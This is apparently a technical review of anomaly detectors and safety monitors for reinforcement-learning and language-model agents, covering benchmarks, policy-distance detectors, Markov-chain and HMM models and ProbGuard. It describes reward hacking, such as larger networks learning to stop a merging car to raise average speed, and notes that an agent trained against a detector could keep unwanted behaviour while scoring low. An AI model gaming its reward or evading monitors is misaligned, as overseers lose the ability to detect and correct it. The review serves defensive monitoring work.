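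DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and 0.83 on the two versions of the noise-only test. It was the best detector in 17 of 18 tests with correlated noise in the observations, and in 11 of 12 where the noise disturbed the state. With a cumulative-sum rule, which adds up evidence over time, DEXTER detected correlated observation noise in an average of 8 to 43 steps in two of the three environments, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM.

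Older tests, with disturbances such as a constant extra force, gave more mixed results. DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM in nine of ten tests with minor disturbances, but PEDM was ahead in nine of ten with severe ones, always with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this because DEXTER needs a window of data before it can compute its statistics. That explains a slow alarm well, but it is less clear why DEXTER usually did worse on the severe version of a disturbance than on the minor one.

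Most of DEXTER's statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced its 794 features per variable with two. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the latest value $x_w$ and the rest of the window:

$$k = c \exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{w-1} (x_w - x_i)^2$$

The constants $c$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. The similarity $k$ is close to $c$ when a signal is steady and falls towards zero when the latest value is far from the others. Roughly, the mean responds to a change in the signal's level, and the similarity responds to a change in its shape. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds on 45 episodes, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

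DEEDEE is also about as accurate as DEXTER, and sometimes much more accurate. It did better in six of twelve tests with correlated observation noise and tied in one, and it did better in ten of twelve where the noise disturbed the state. In one of these, with a simulated robot arm, its AUROC was 0.87 against DEXTER's 0.51. Aljaafari and colleagues' table shows PEDM ahead of DEEDEE in one of the twelve tests with observation noise, by 0.87 to 0.82, although they claim that DEEDEE won all twelve. PEDM also remained far better at detecting four of five severe constant disturbances of the robot arm, with AUROCs of at least 0.95 against at most 0.72. Some of DEEDEE's gains over DEXTER may come from tuning, since the researchers used 100 extra episodes to choose $\sigma$.

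They do not explain why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise without measuring correlation. Part of the reason may be that the mean of a ten-value window varies almost three times as widely once the correlation starts, which an isolation forest can detect. Unrelated noise values tend to cancel, so the standard deviation of the mean of ten is only 0.32 times that of a single value. For correlated noise with $\phi = 0.95$ and the same overall variance, the figure is 0.92, because the ten values usually lie on the same side of zero.

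Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses the agent's actions. If a robot arm starts to shake, either detector may raise an alarm, but its score will be the same whether the cause is a bad policy or a loose joint.

### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a game where the agent fires a main engine and two side engines to land a spacecraft. The detectors learned from 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then scored 20 runs for each kind of fault, with the fault always starting at step 166.

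Starting the fault at a fixed step creates a problem, because a lander moves differently late in a run even when nothing is wrong. A detector whose score drifts upwards over time would therefore seem to be good at finding faults. To avoid this, the benchmark compares each score after the fault begins with a matched-time negative, which is the score at the same step of a fault-free run with the same random seed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when the comparison was with earlier steps, but only 0.54 with matched-time negatives.

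The table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault and that detector's average delay before an alarm. A run with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random noise in the observations | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
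| Sudden shift in all readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine control | State density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The time-series detector computes statistics over a moving window, much as DEXTER does. The state-density detector estimates how common each state was in the normal runs. It was the best at detecting the only action fault, in which the control repeats the same engine command whatever the policy chooses. PEDM was the best at detecting each of the three changes in dynamics, though it did little better than chance when the change applied only to the main engine.

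The state-density detector responded to the stuck control only indirectly. The fault pushed the lander into states that were rare in normal runs, and these raised the score. PEDM received the action the policy had commanded, so it could detect only that the craft had moved unexpectedly. The benchmark also stored the action the simulator carried out, and checking whether the two actions matched would probably have been a better test for this fault than any of the eight detectors.

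PEDM had the best average AUROC, at 0.874, but also the longest average delay, at 272 steps. Its alarm threshold was the largest error in a set of held-out normal transitions, and many faulty steps had errors larger than usual but below that threshold. When all movements were larger than normal, the time-series detector had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM (0.899) and raised its alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. PEDM's AUROC rose with the size of the fault, from 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal to 0.93 when they were 2.2 times as large as normal.

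The benchmark is useful for choosing a detector of environmental faults, but every run used the same trained policy in the same game, so it includes no test in which the agent itself has changed.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed an early version of that missing test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward formula its designers wrote (the proxy reward) but does badly at what they wanted (the true reward).

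In one example, a car joins a busy road. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the agent for a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged. This kept traffic on the main road moving and raised the average speed, but left the people in the stopped car stuck. Four of the nine badly specified rewards produced a sudden change of this kind as the networks grew, so the change was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks. The car's sensors and the physics of the road were normal throughout, so a detector like PEDM would have found no change in the dynamics.

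The researchers proposed a task called Polynomaly, in which a detector receives a trusted policy whose results are acceptable but not the best possible, and must decide whether each of a set of other policies is acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled these policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, because smaller networks in the earlier experiments got reasonable true rewards without reward hacking.

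The researchers' detectors compare what the two policies would do in the same situation. They run the unknown policy and stop at regular intervals to look at the state it has reached. In that state, the unknown policy gives a probability distribution $P$ over actions, and the trusted policy gives another, $Q$. The detectors measure the distance between them in one of two ways:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

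$$H^2(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far each policy $P$ is from the average of the two, $M$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$. The second is the squared Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues call the Hellinger distance. For continuous actions, such as a car's acceleration, the sums become integrals. Both measures are zero if the policies are identical. If the policies have no actions in common, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the squared Hellinger distance is 1.

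The microdrone's normal policy takes the suspect action with probability 0.1, and its faulty policy takes it with probability 0.9. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies is 0.37, and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.40.

In the traffic tasks, the detectors compared the policies at every tenth step of five runs of 270 steps each. In a simulated epidemic, where the agent tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules each day, they compared the policies on every day of 32 runs of 200 days each. A policy's final score was either the mean or the range of all the distances.

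It makes sense to use the states that the unknown policy visits, because the unknown policy might act like the trusted one in ordinary traffic and differ only in a situation it caused, such as a queue behind its stopped car. But the trusted policy may never have been in that situation during training, so its action probabilities there could be unreliable.

In some of Polynomaly's five tasks, the proxy reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong weights. In others, it measures the wrong thing, such as speed instead of journey time, or covers only part of the road.

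| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, part of the road | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

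The percentages are AUROCs. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and none was the best on all five. The tasks also have very few policies. The first has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by almost five points.

The F1 scores overstate how well the detectors performed. On the first task, each of the three detectors had a best F1 of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them are problematic.

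A detector's performance can depend heavily on how it combines its distances. On the epidemic task, using the range of the Hellinger distances instead of their mean raised the AUROC from 59.5% to 88.1%. The policies probably agreed on most days and disagreed sharply on a few, which would have little effect on the mean of 200 distances but could have a large effect on the range. Pan and colleagues describe one such difference, in which a larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than a smaller one, before there were many visible signs of infection.

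### Better and worse policies can be equally distant

A new policy can be the same distance from a trusted policy whether it is better or worse. Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly between two actions, one of which is usually better. A good new policy takes the better action 90% of the time, and a bad one takes it 10% of the time. Both have a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.11 from the trusted policy, so no threshold on that distance can separate them.

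This is a difficulty for Polynomaly because its trusted policies are only moderately good. A larger network can differ from the trusted policy because it hacks its reward or because it drives better. In the "wrong measure" traffic task, the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units, and detection with either mean distance was close to chance, perhaps because almost any competent driver would have differed from that policy.

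The detector needs some information about results to tell an improvement from a fault. The true reward would be enough, but Pan and colleagues designed the task for situations where it is rarely or never available. A distance can still help a human reviewer by showing the states where the two policies disagree most. In the merging example, these would probably include the moment when the car stops for no good reason, which a person could immediately recognise as a problem.

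The detector also needs the action probabilities of both policies. If an operator has only a log of actions, the nearest equivalent is the score $S$ from the first section, with the trusted policy as $\pi_0$. Pan and colleagues suggest using a detector during training to discourage unwanted behaviour, but they warn that the agent would then be optimising against it. A policy could learn to get a low anomaly score while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

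### Learning from normal behaviour alone

OIL-AD, Wang and colleagues' method for sequences of decisions, learns from recordings of normal agents and needs no trusted policy or reward signal. A transformer, a type of neural network designed for sequences, learns to imitate the agents' choices. For each state $s$, it produces a number $q(s,a)$ for every action $a$, and a softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. OIL-AD treats $q(s,a)$ as an estimate of how good the action is and uses these estimates to calculate two features for each window of behaviour.

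The first feature, action optimality, measures how far the chosen actions fall below the best available ones. Because of the softmax, the gap at each step has a simple meaning:

$$q(s,a^*) - q(s,a) = \log \pi(a^* \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest value. The gap is the surprisal of the agent's choice minus that of the most probable choice. Unlike ordinary surprisal, it doesn't build up over a long but normal trace, because an agent that chooses evenly between two equally good searches has a gap of zero at every step.

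The second feature, sequential association, measures whether the agent seems to be getting closer to a goal. OIL-AD estimates the value of each state as

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between these values and time. The result is 1 if the values always rise and −1 if they always fall. A taxi on a long detour might make a series of plausible turns, but the values should stop rising as it moves away from its destination.

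Wang and colleagues prove that the values of an optimal policy rise under certain conditions, such as when nothing in the environment is random and the agent receives the same penalty at every step until it reaches its goal. In other settings, they assume that values rise and build this assumption into the training. The network first learns to imitate the normal agents, and then also learns to produce values that rise along their trajectories. Finally, an isolation forest learns which combinations of the two features are normal.

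The researchers tested OIL-AD on LunarLander, on taxi journeys in Chengdu, China, and on cargo ships and tankers in Australia's Bass Strait. They created one group of anomalies by changing the policy. For taxis and ships, they replaced 60% of a normal route with a detour, and for LunarLander they used agents that landed badly. They created the other group by giving the taxis random moves and adding noise to the measurements of the ships and landers. The noisy measurements are perception anomalies, so detecting them is little evidence that OIL-AD can detect unusual behaviour.

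| Data | F1, changed policy | F1, random moves or noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| LunarLander | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Chengdu taxis | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Bass Strait ships | 39.6% | 45.5% |

OIL-AD had the highest F1 in every column, but LunarLander was an easier test than the taxi detours. The bad LunarLander agents had an average reward of 57, compared with 281 for the normal ones, and an older type of recurrent network also reached an F1 of 96.4% on them. On the taxi detours, OIL-AD was well ahead of the next best method, which scored 65.2%.

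The ships were the hardest case. OIL-AD caught 64% of the detours, but only 29% of its alarms were correct. The normal taxis had only three destinations, whereas the ships could be heading almost anywhere, which made it difficult to learn what a ship's progress towards a goal looks like. These figures may be optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tuned every method for the best F1 score.

Training with both imitation and rising values gave an average F1 of 74.0%, compared with 57.6% for imitation alone and 35.9% for rising values alone. The only exception was the ship detours, where rising values alone did very slightly better than the combination.

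OIL-AD learns which actions are good entirely from what normal agents do. If a taxi driver finds a faster road that nobody in the data has used, the action-optimality score may be poor, although the state values might still rise. OIL-AD can therefore flag an improvement as a fault, as policy distance can.

### Unfamiliar states

DEEDEE and *OOD-RL-Bench* both appeared after OIL-AD and concentrate on changed environments. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) comes closer to addressing the agent's behaviour by distinguishing two situations. Either the environment responds to actions differently than in training, or the environment is unchanged but the agent reaches a state that it rarely or never encountered in training. The paper argues that PEDM and similar detectors can't identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of a problem.

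Checking for unfamiliar states would catch some faulty policies. For example, a policy that flew the lander far above the landing area could reach positions that no normal run had visited, even though the engines and gravity were working as usual.

The proposed detector uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. It is trained on normal transitions from one state to the next, so a poor reconstruction is a sign that a transition is unfamiliar. The threshold is set by conformal prediction, which in its standard form scores a separate set of normal transitions and picks a threshold that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceed. New normal transitions will then exceed it about as rarely, provided they come from the same source as the separate set.

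This kind of guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any particular share of anomalies. Aljaafari and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to the quality of the reconstructions. The method also can't help much when a policy misbehaves in familiar states. For example, cars often wait to join a busy road, so a stationary car there is a familiar sight. A detector would have to compare the car's action with a normal driver's to notice that the car is waiting despite a safe gap in traffic.

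## How does a probabilistic model score a trajectory?

To compare an agent's actions with normal ones, a detector needs a probability for each action a normal agent might take. An operator without a trusted policy can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action follows another in past traces. The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, which assumes that the probability of the next action depends only on the current one.

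### Counting what follows what

Suppose the records agent's normal traces contain 100 examples of what it did after each of these three actions (the counts are invented):

| Current action | Then search | Then read | Then summarise | Then send |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search | 19 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Read | 9 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
| Summarise | 5 | 4 | 1 | 90 |

The obvious way to estimate each transition's probability is to divide its count by the row total, which gives 1% for "send" after "read". But "send" after "search" gets a probability of zero, so its surprisal is infinite, like that of the first calendar call.

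A Bayesian model avoids this by treating the four probabilities in a row as unknown. It starts with a prior, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that action $k$ comes next, and $\alpha_k$ is the prior's weight for that action. If every weight is 1, the prior is uniform, so all sets of probabilities are equally plausible before any data arrive. If action $k$ then occurs $n_k$ times, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with weights $\alpha_k + n_k$. The average of $\theta_k$ over the posterior is the probability of the next action:

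$$P(k \mid \text{counts}) = \frac{n_k + \alpha_k}{\sum_j (n_j + \alpha_j)}$$

With a uniform prior, "summarise" after "read" has a probability of 91/104 and "send" has 2/104. The arithmetic is the same as for the imaginary calls in the calendar example. The surprisals are 0.2 and 5.7 bits. Bits use base-2 logarithms, so each extra bit means half the probability.

If the agent searches, reads, summarises and sends, the trace's three transitions add up to a score of about 0.75 bits. If it searches, reads and sends the document without summarising it, the two transitions add up to 6.1 bits, nearly all from the second.

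### Why sparse data gives a weaker alarm

Suppose the operator has seen only ten actions after "read": nine times "summarise", once "search", and never "send" or "read". The probability of "send" is then 1/14, and its surprisal is 3.8 bits. That is less than the 5.7 bits it had with 100 observations, even though only the larger sample included a "send".

This is sensible, because ten observations can't show that an action is rare. After ten observations, a 95% credible interval for the probability of "send" runs from about 0.2% to 25%. After 100, the interval is about 0.2% to 5%. The estimate is Bayesian because it combines a prior with the data and averages over all the values that remain plausible. Raw frequencies would give an infinite surprisal from the small sample and 6.6 bits from the large one, which is the opposite of what an operator wants.

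The prior matters most when data are scarce. Lowering the prior weights from 1 to 0.1 raises the surprisal of "send" from 3.8 to 6.7 bits after ten observations, but only from 5.7 to 6.5 bits after 100. An operator with similar agents could base the weights on those agents' counts.

### How much memory does the model need?

A Markov chain with one step of memory can't distinguish an agent that checks one extra contract from an agent that is stuck in a loop. In the example, each loop from "read" to "search" and back adds 3.7 bits, whether it is the first or the fortieth.

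The model could use the last two actions instead of one, but it would then have 16 rows of counts instead of four. The data in each row would be sparser and the alarms weaker. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a program that tests whether the extra memory is worth having. It fits both models and compares them with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each probability it has to estimate:

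$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the models with one and two steps of memory, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of free probabilities. TraceToChain keeps the simpler model if the result is positive. With four actions, $k_1$ is 12 and $k_2$ is 48, so the two-step model is chosen only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 36.

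TraceToChain measures reliability rather than detecting anomalies. It fits Markov chains that end in success or failure and uses them to forecast the share of runs that will have succeeded by a given step. The researchers fitted chains to half the traces from seven simulated agent systems, and the forecasts differed from the other half by at most 5.3 percentage points. They left raw traces from SWE-bench (software repairs) and τ-bench (customer service) for future work, so the result is only weak evidence that a Markov chain describes real language-model agents well.

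### Hidden modes

An agent's next action may also depend on something that no log records, such as whether it is making progress. A hidden Markov model represents this as an unseen mode that changes from step to step and affects the choice of action. The records agent might have two modes, "on task" and "stuck". After each action, the model updates the probability $b_t(j)$ that the agent is in mode $j$:

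$$b_t(j) \propto B_j(a_t) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, A_{ij}$$

The matrix $A$ contains the probabilities of moving from one mode to another, and $B_j(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in mode $j$. Before the values are scaled to add up to one, their total is the probability the model gave the latest action.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of being stuck at its first action. If it is on task, it has a 5% chance of becoming stuck at the next step, and if it is stuck, it has a 90% chance of staying stuck. It searches 30% of the time when on task and 90% of the time when stuck. Five searches in a row then give these results:

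| Search | Probability that the agent is stuck | Surprisal of this search (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.4 |

The surprisal falls as the agent becomes more likely to be stuck, because the model expects a stuck agent to search again. If the baseline data include stuck agents, being stuck is normal by the definition of $S$, and a threshold on surprisal may never raise an alarm. An operator who wants to detect stuck agents should use the probability of the stuck mode instead.

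That requires knowing which mode is which, and a model trained on unlabelled data doesn't provide names for its modes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted hidden Markov models to long question-and-answer sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They recorded only whether each answer was right, and placed Dirichlet priors on the rows of the transition matrix. For Claude's reading and reasoning questions, they chose a model with three hidden states, whose success rates were 95%, 16% and 66%. Each state had at least a 93% chance of continuing to the next question. The researchers say that the states have no predefined meaning, so calling the second one "confused" would be an interpretation.

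The states may not be real. On later questions from the same session, the three-state model gave the outcomes only about 1.2 times the probability that a one-state model did. Shuffling the order of the questions and outcomes, which should destroy any lasting modes, hardly changed the reliability estimate or its uncertainty. This study was about reliability, but an anomaly detector that models hidden modes would face the same problem.

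### Drones on the water and robots at home

Roboticists have used hidden Markov models for longer, usually with sensor readings rather than discrete actions. The standard alarm uses the likelihood of those readings. In *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (2017), for example, a robot has a separate model for each skill. The detector adds up the log-likelihood of the readings during a movement and raises an alarm if the total falls below a threshold learned from normal runs of that skill.

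Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020), in *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, argued that likelihoods are noisy and hard to set thresholds for, since they have no fixed range. They trained a hidden Markov model on normal runs, with a Gaussian distribution of sensor readings for each hidden state. During a new run, their detector takes a sliding window of recent readings and works out the most probable sequence of states. It then fits a new Gaussian to the readings from the most frequent state and measures its squared Hellinger distance from the normal one. If the readings have one dimension and the two distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance is

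$$H^2 = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two means. If a boat's usual speed in some state rises by two standard deviations, the distance is 0.39. It can never exceed 1, however fast the boat goes.

Azzalini and colleagues tested the method on 11 runs of aquatic drones that monitor water and 149 runs of robots that help elderly people at home. The detector found anomalies in both the route and the speed of the drones, and they report that it improved the area under the ROC curve by 6% over standard methods. That gain is modest, but the detector achieved it with few runs, while the neural-network detectors they considered as alternatives needed thousands.

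This detector compares readings within a state and doesn't directly score the order of the states. A second method by Azzalini and colleagues includes the order, but only after a run has finished. It fits a new hidden Markov model to the run and calculates its distance from the normal model:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{2}\left[H^2(b_i, b'_i) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\sqrt{a_{ij}}-\sqrt{a'_{ij}}\right)^2}\,\right]$$

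The first term compares the readings in state $i$, and the second compares the probabilities of what follows that state. The weight $\ell_i$ is the long-run share of time spent in state $i$. The sum shows which state changed and whether the change was in its readings or in what followed.

Even when an alarm about a robot's movement is correct, the cause may lie outside the robot's policy. Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2022) applied the online method to a Kairos robot that travels between two positions in a factory laboratory in Verona. In *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0* (2023), they divided the distance into components and traced one strange movement to a window that had made the robot's laser scanner give a wrong reading. In this report's terms, a perception anomaly had led to unusual behaviour.

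### Networks for self-monitoring vehicles

A dynamic Bayesian network extends the same idea to several variables. It is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, both within a time step and from one step to the next. A hidden Markov model is a simple case, with one hidden variable and one observation per step. Slavic (2024), in *Emergent self-awareness in multi-sensor physical agents*, used these networks for vehicles that monitor themselves, partly because the networks can combine data from several sensors and people can interpret them.

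In *A Multi-Perspective Approach to Anomaly Detection for Self-Aware Embodied Agents*, Baydoun, Rayanbakhsh and colleagues (2018) applied the basic method to iCab, a small vehicle that patrolled a rectangular route. They learned its usual velocity at each point and divided the area into zones where that velocity was nearly constant. Each zone had a Kalman filter, which forecasts the next position and corrects the forecast when a new measurement arrives. The anomaly score was the distance between the forecast and the measured position.

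On the test laps, the vehicle had to steer round a person standing in its way. The score rose above the threshold twice during each manoeuvre, once as the vehicle swerved out and once as it came back. The score fell between these peaks because the vehicle was travelling parallel to its usual route. Ordinary bends caused smaller peaks that stayed below the threshold.

The position model correctly detected that the vehicle had left its route, but the vehicle was right to steer round a pedestrian. The filters had no information about the pedestrian. Baydoun and colleagues also trained neural networks on video from the vehicle's camera. The networks' score rose slightly when the pedestrian came into view, before the swerve began, so a monitor with both signals could at least connect the swerve with its cause.

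In *Interpretable Anomaly Detection Using a Generalized Markov Jump Particle Filter*, Slavic, Marin and colleagues (2021) built a network with separate levels for a vehicle's zone, turning angle, acceleration and position. They trained it on normal patrols and tested it on pedestrian avoidance, a U-turn and an emergency stop. During the U-turn, anomalies were very high at the zone level but not at the turning and acceleration levels, because the vehicle was crossing familiar zones in the wrong order. A single score based on position errors wouldn't have shown why the U-turn was anomalous.

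These vehicle experiments show what the scores look like during a few manoeuvres, but neither study gives a detection rate for the iCab tests. Slavic and colleagues report 73% accuracy on a different task, in which their models classified motorway trips by five drivers as normal, drowsy or aggressive. Guessing would give 33%.

### Predicting a named danger

A Markov chain can also estimate the probability that an agent will stay safe from now on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents this way and intervenes when the probability falls below a threshold.

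One of their examples is a household robot that must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert writes predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of answers is one state, so three predicates give at most eight states. ProbGuard converts the agent's past runs into sequences of these states and estimates the probability of each transition:

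$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the agent went from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of transitions from state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow state $i$. This is the Dirichlet estimate with a uniform prior, except that impossible transitions keep a probability of zero. For example, a car that has crashed can't reach its destination.

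The probability $r(s)$ of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ is the average of the same probability over the next states:

$$r(s) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, r(s')$$

Let $r$ be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the task has ended safely. Suppose the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen. At each step, it has a 60% chance of returning and finishing safely, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of passing the time limit, which is unsafe. Then $r = 0.1 + 0.3r$, so $r$ is 1/7 and the probability of staying safe is about 0.86. If the monitor requires a probability of at least 0.9, it would intervene before anything unsafe had happened. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the language model's prompt that names the rule and explains the prediction.

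The researchers first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that uses neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. In a simulator, they used seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and learned each chain from 30 runs. They measured false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios.

| Required probability of staying safe | Shortest average warning | Median | Longest | False-alarm rate |
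|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The monitor gave a warning in every scenario, but at the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The 38.7-second warning came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so it is poor evidence that the monitor can predict violations early.

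Wang, Poskitt and colleagues conclude that ProbGuard warns earlier than REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. However, REDriver at its strictest setting warned earlier than ProbGuard at its 0.3 setting in three scenarios, later in two and equally early in two. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the two monitors can't be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

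The household tests used a language-model agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The results show what an intervention costs:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
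| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold almost eliminated unsafe behaviour, but it also cut completed tasks by more than four-fifths. About 1.3 tasks went unfinished for every unsafe run it prevented. The warning prevented fewer unsafe runs, but only about 0.4 tasks went unfinished for each one prevented, so it was the better choice unless the danger was severe.

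ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee about the accuracy of its probabilities, but these experiments used too few traces for it to apply. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces, instead of 30, to give 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1. Driving is harder still, because a car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and some transitions have probabilities below one in 100,000. The imaginary observation added by smoothing can greatly exaggerate the probability of such a rare transition, so for driving they used raw frequencies and accepted a weaker guarantee.

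### A danger that nobody named

ProbGuard can detect some behaviour that an anomaly score would miss. If the household robot leaves the stove on in most runs, this is normal and $S$ stays low. ProbGuard would fit its chain to the same runs, in which leaving the kitchen often leads to danger, so it would estimate a low probability of staying safe. The same approach could catch the records agent attaching bank details to every summary, if an expert had defined this as unsafe.

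But ProbGuard needs that definition. If the robot puts a telephone in the oven and no predicate mentions telephones, the state may be the same as during normal cooking, in which case the monitor's estimate wouldn't change. ProbGuard can therefore predict dangers that people have already thought of, but it can't replace a detector of unforeseen behaviour.

### What the states leave out

All these models need a manageable set of states. This is reasonable for a patrol vehicle with one route, but a language-model agent may write its own programs, visit any website and send any text. Liu and colleagues describe such an agent's possible actions as a rich set of calls to external tools, and note that the number of tools keeps growing. Two calls to the same tool can also have different purposes.

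An operator can always make the set smaller by ignoring details, but the model can't detect an anomaly in details it ignores. In the records agent's Markov chain, a summary emailed to the employee who asked for it and a summary emailed to a stranger both appear as "send". Both traces score 0.75 bits, and their scores would still be equal if the model had more data.

Emails to colleagues and emails to strangers can get different scores if the operator splits "send" into "send inside the company" and "send outside it". Suppose all 90 emails in the "summarise" row went to colleagues. With five possible next actions, an email to a colleague has a surprisal of 0.2 bits and an email to a stranger has a surprisal of 6.7 bits. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) likewise describes a detector that uses the content of tool calls as well as information about the calls.

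However, each added detail makes the data sparser. Ten yes-or-no questions about an action give 1,024 possible states and more than a million possible transitions, so many rows might have only a few observations. If a row has two observations, both of the same next state, and the prior is uniform, the surprisal of that state is only 1.6 bits lower than that of a state that has never followed. The model would have enough detail to represent an anomaly but too little data to score it much higher than a normal transition.

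The choice of states also determines how much of the past the model can use. A predicate such as "the agent has opened more than 20 contracts in this task" would let even a one-step chain distinguish the four-hundredth read from the second. But people will only think to include that predicate if they expect that kind of behaviour. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse set of predicates can miss delayed effects and produce inaccurate estimates of risk. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this error, because it holds only if the states are adequate.

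TraceToChain chooses its states automatically, without an expert. It describes each step with numbers, using either simple rules or a language model that encodes the agent's written reasoning, and then groups similar steps. It picks the number of groups that gives the clearest separation, but the clearest groups may not be the most useful. For example, an email to a colleague and one to a stranger may differ by only a few characters and end up in the same group. A language model could label the steps by meaning instead, but its labelling errors would carry over into the chain.

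The objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose agents and much weaker for agents with a narrow job. For an agent with four tools and thousands of similar traces, a small chain takes little compute, and an operator can see which transition caused an alarm. For an agent that writes a new program for every task, it's hard to choose states that are both common enough to count and detailed enough to reveal misuse.

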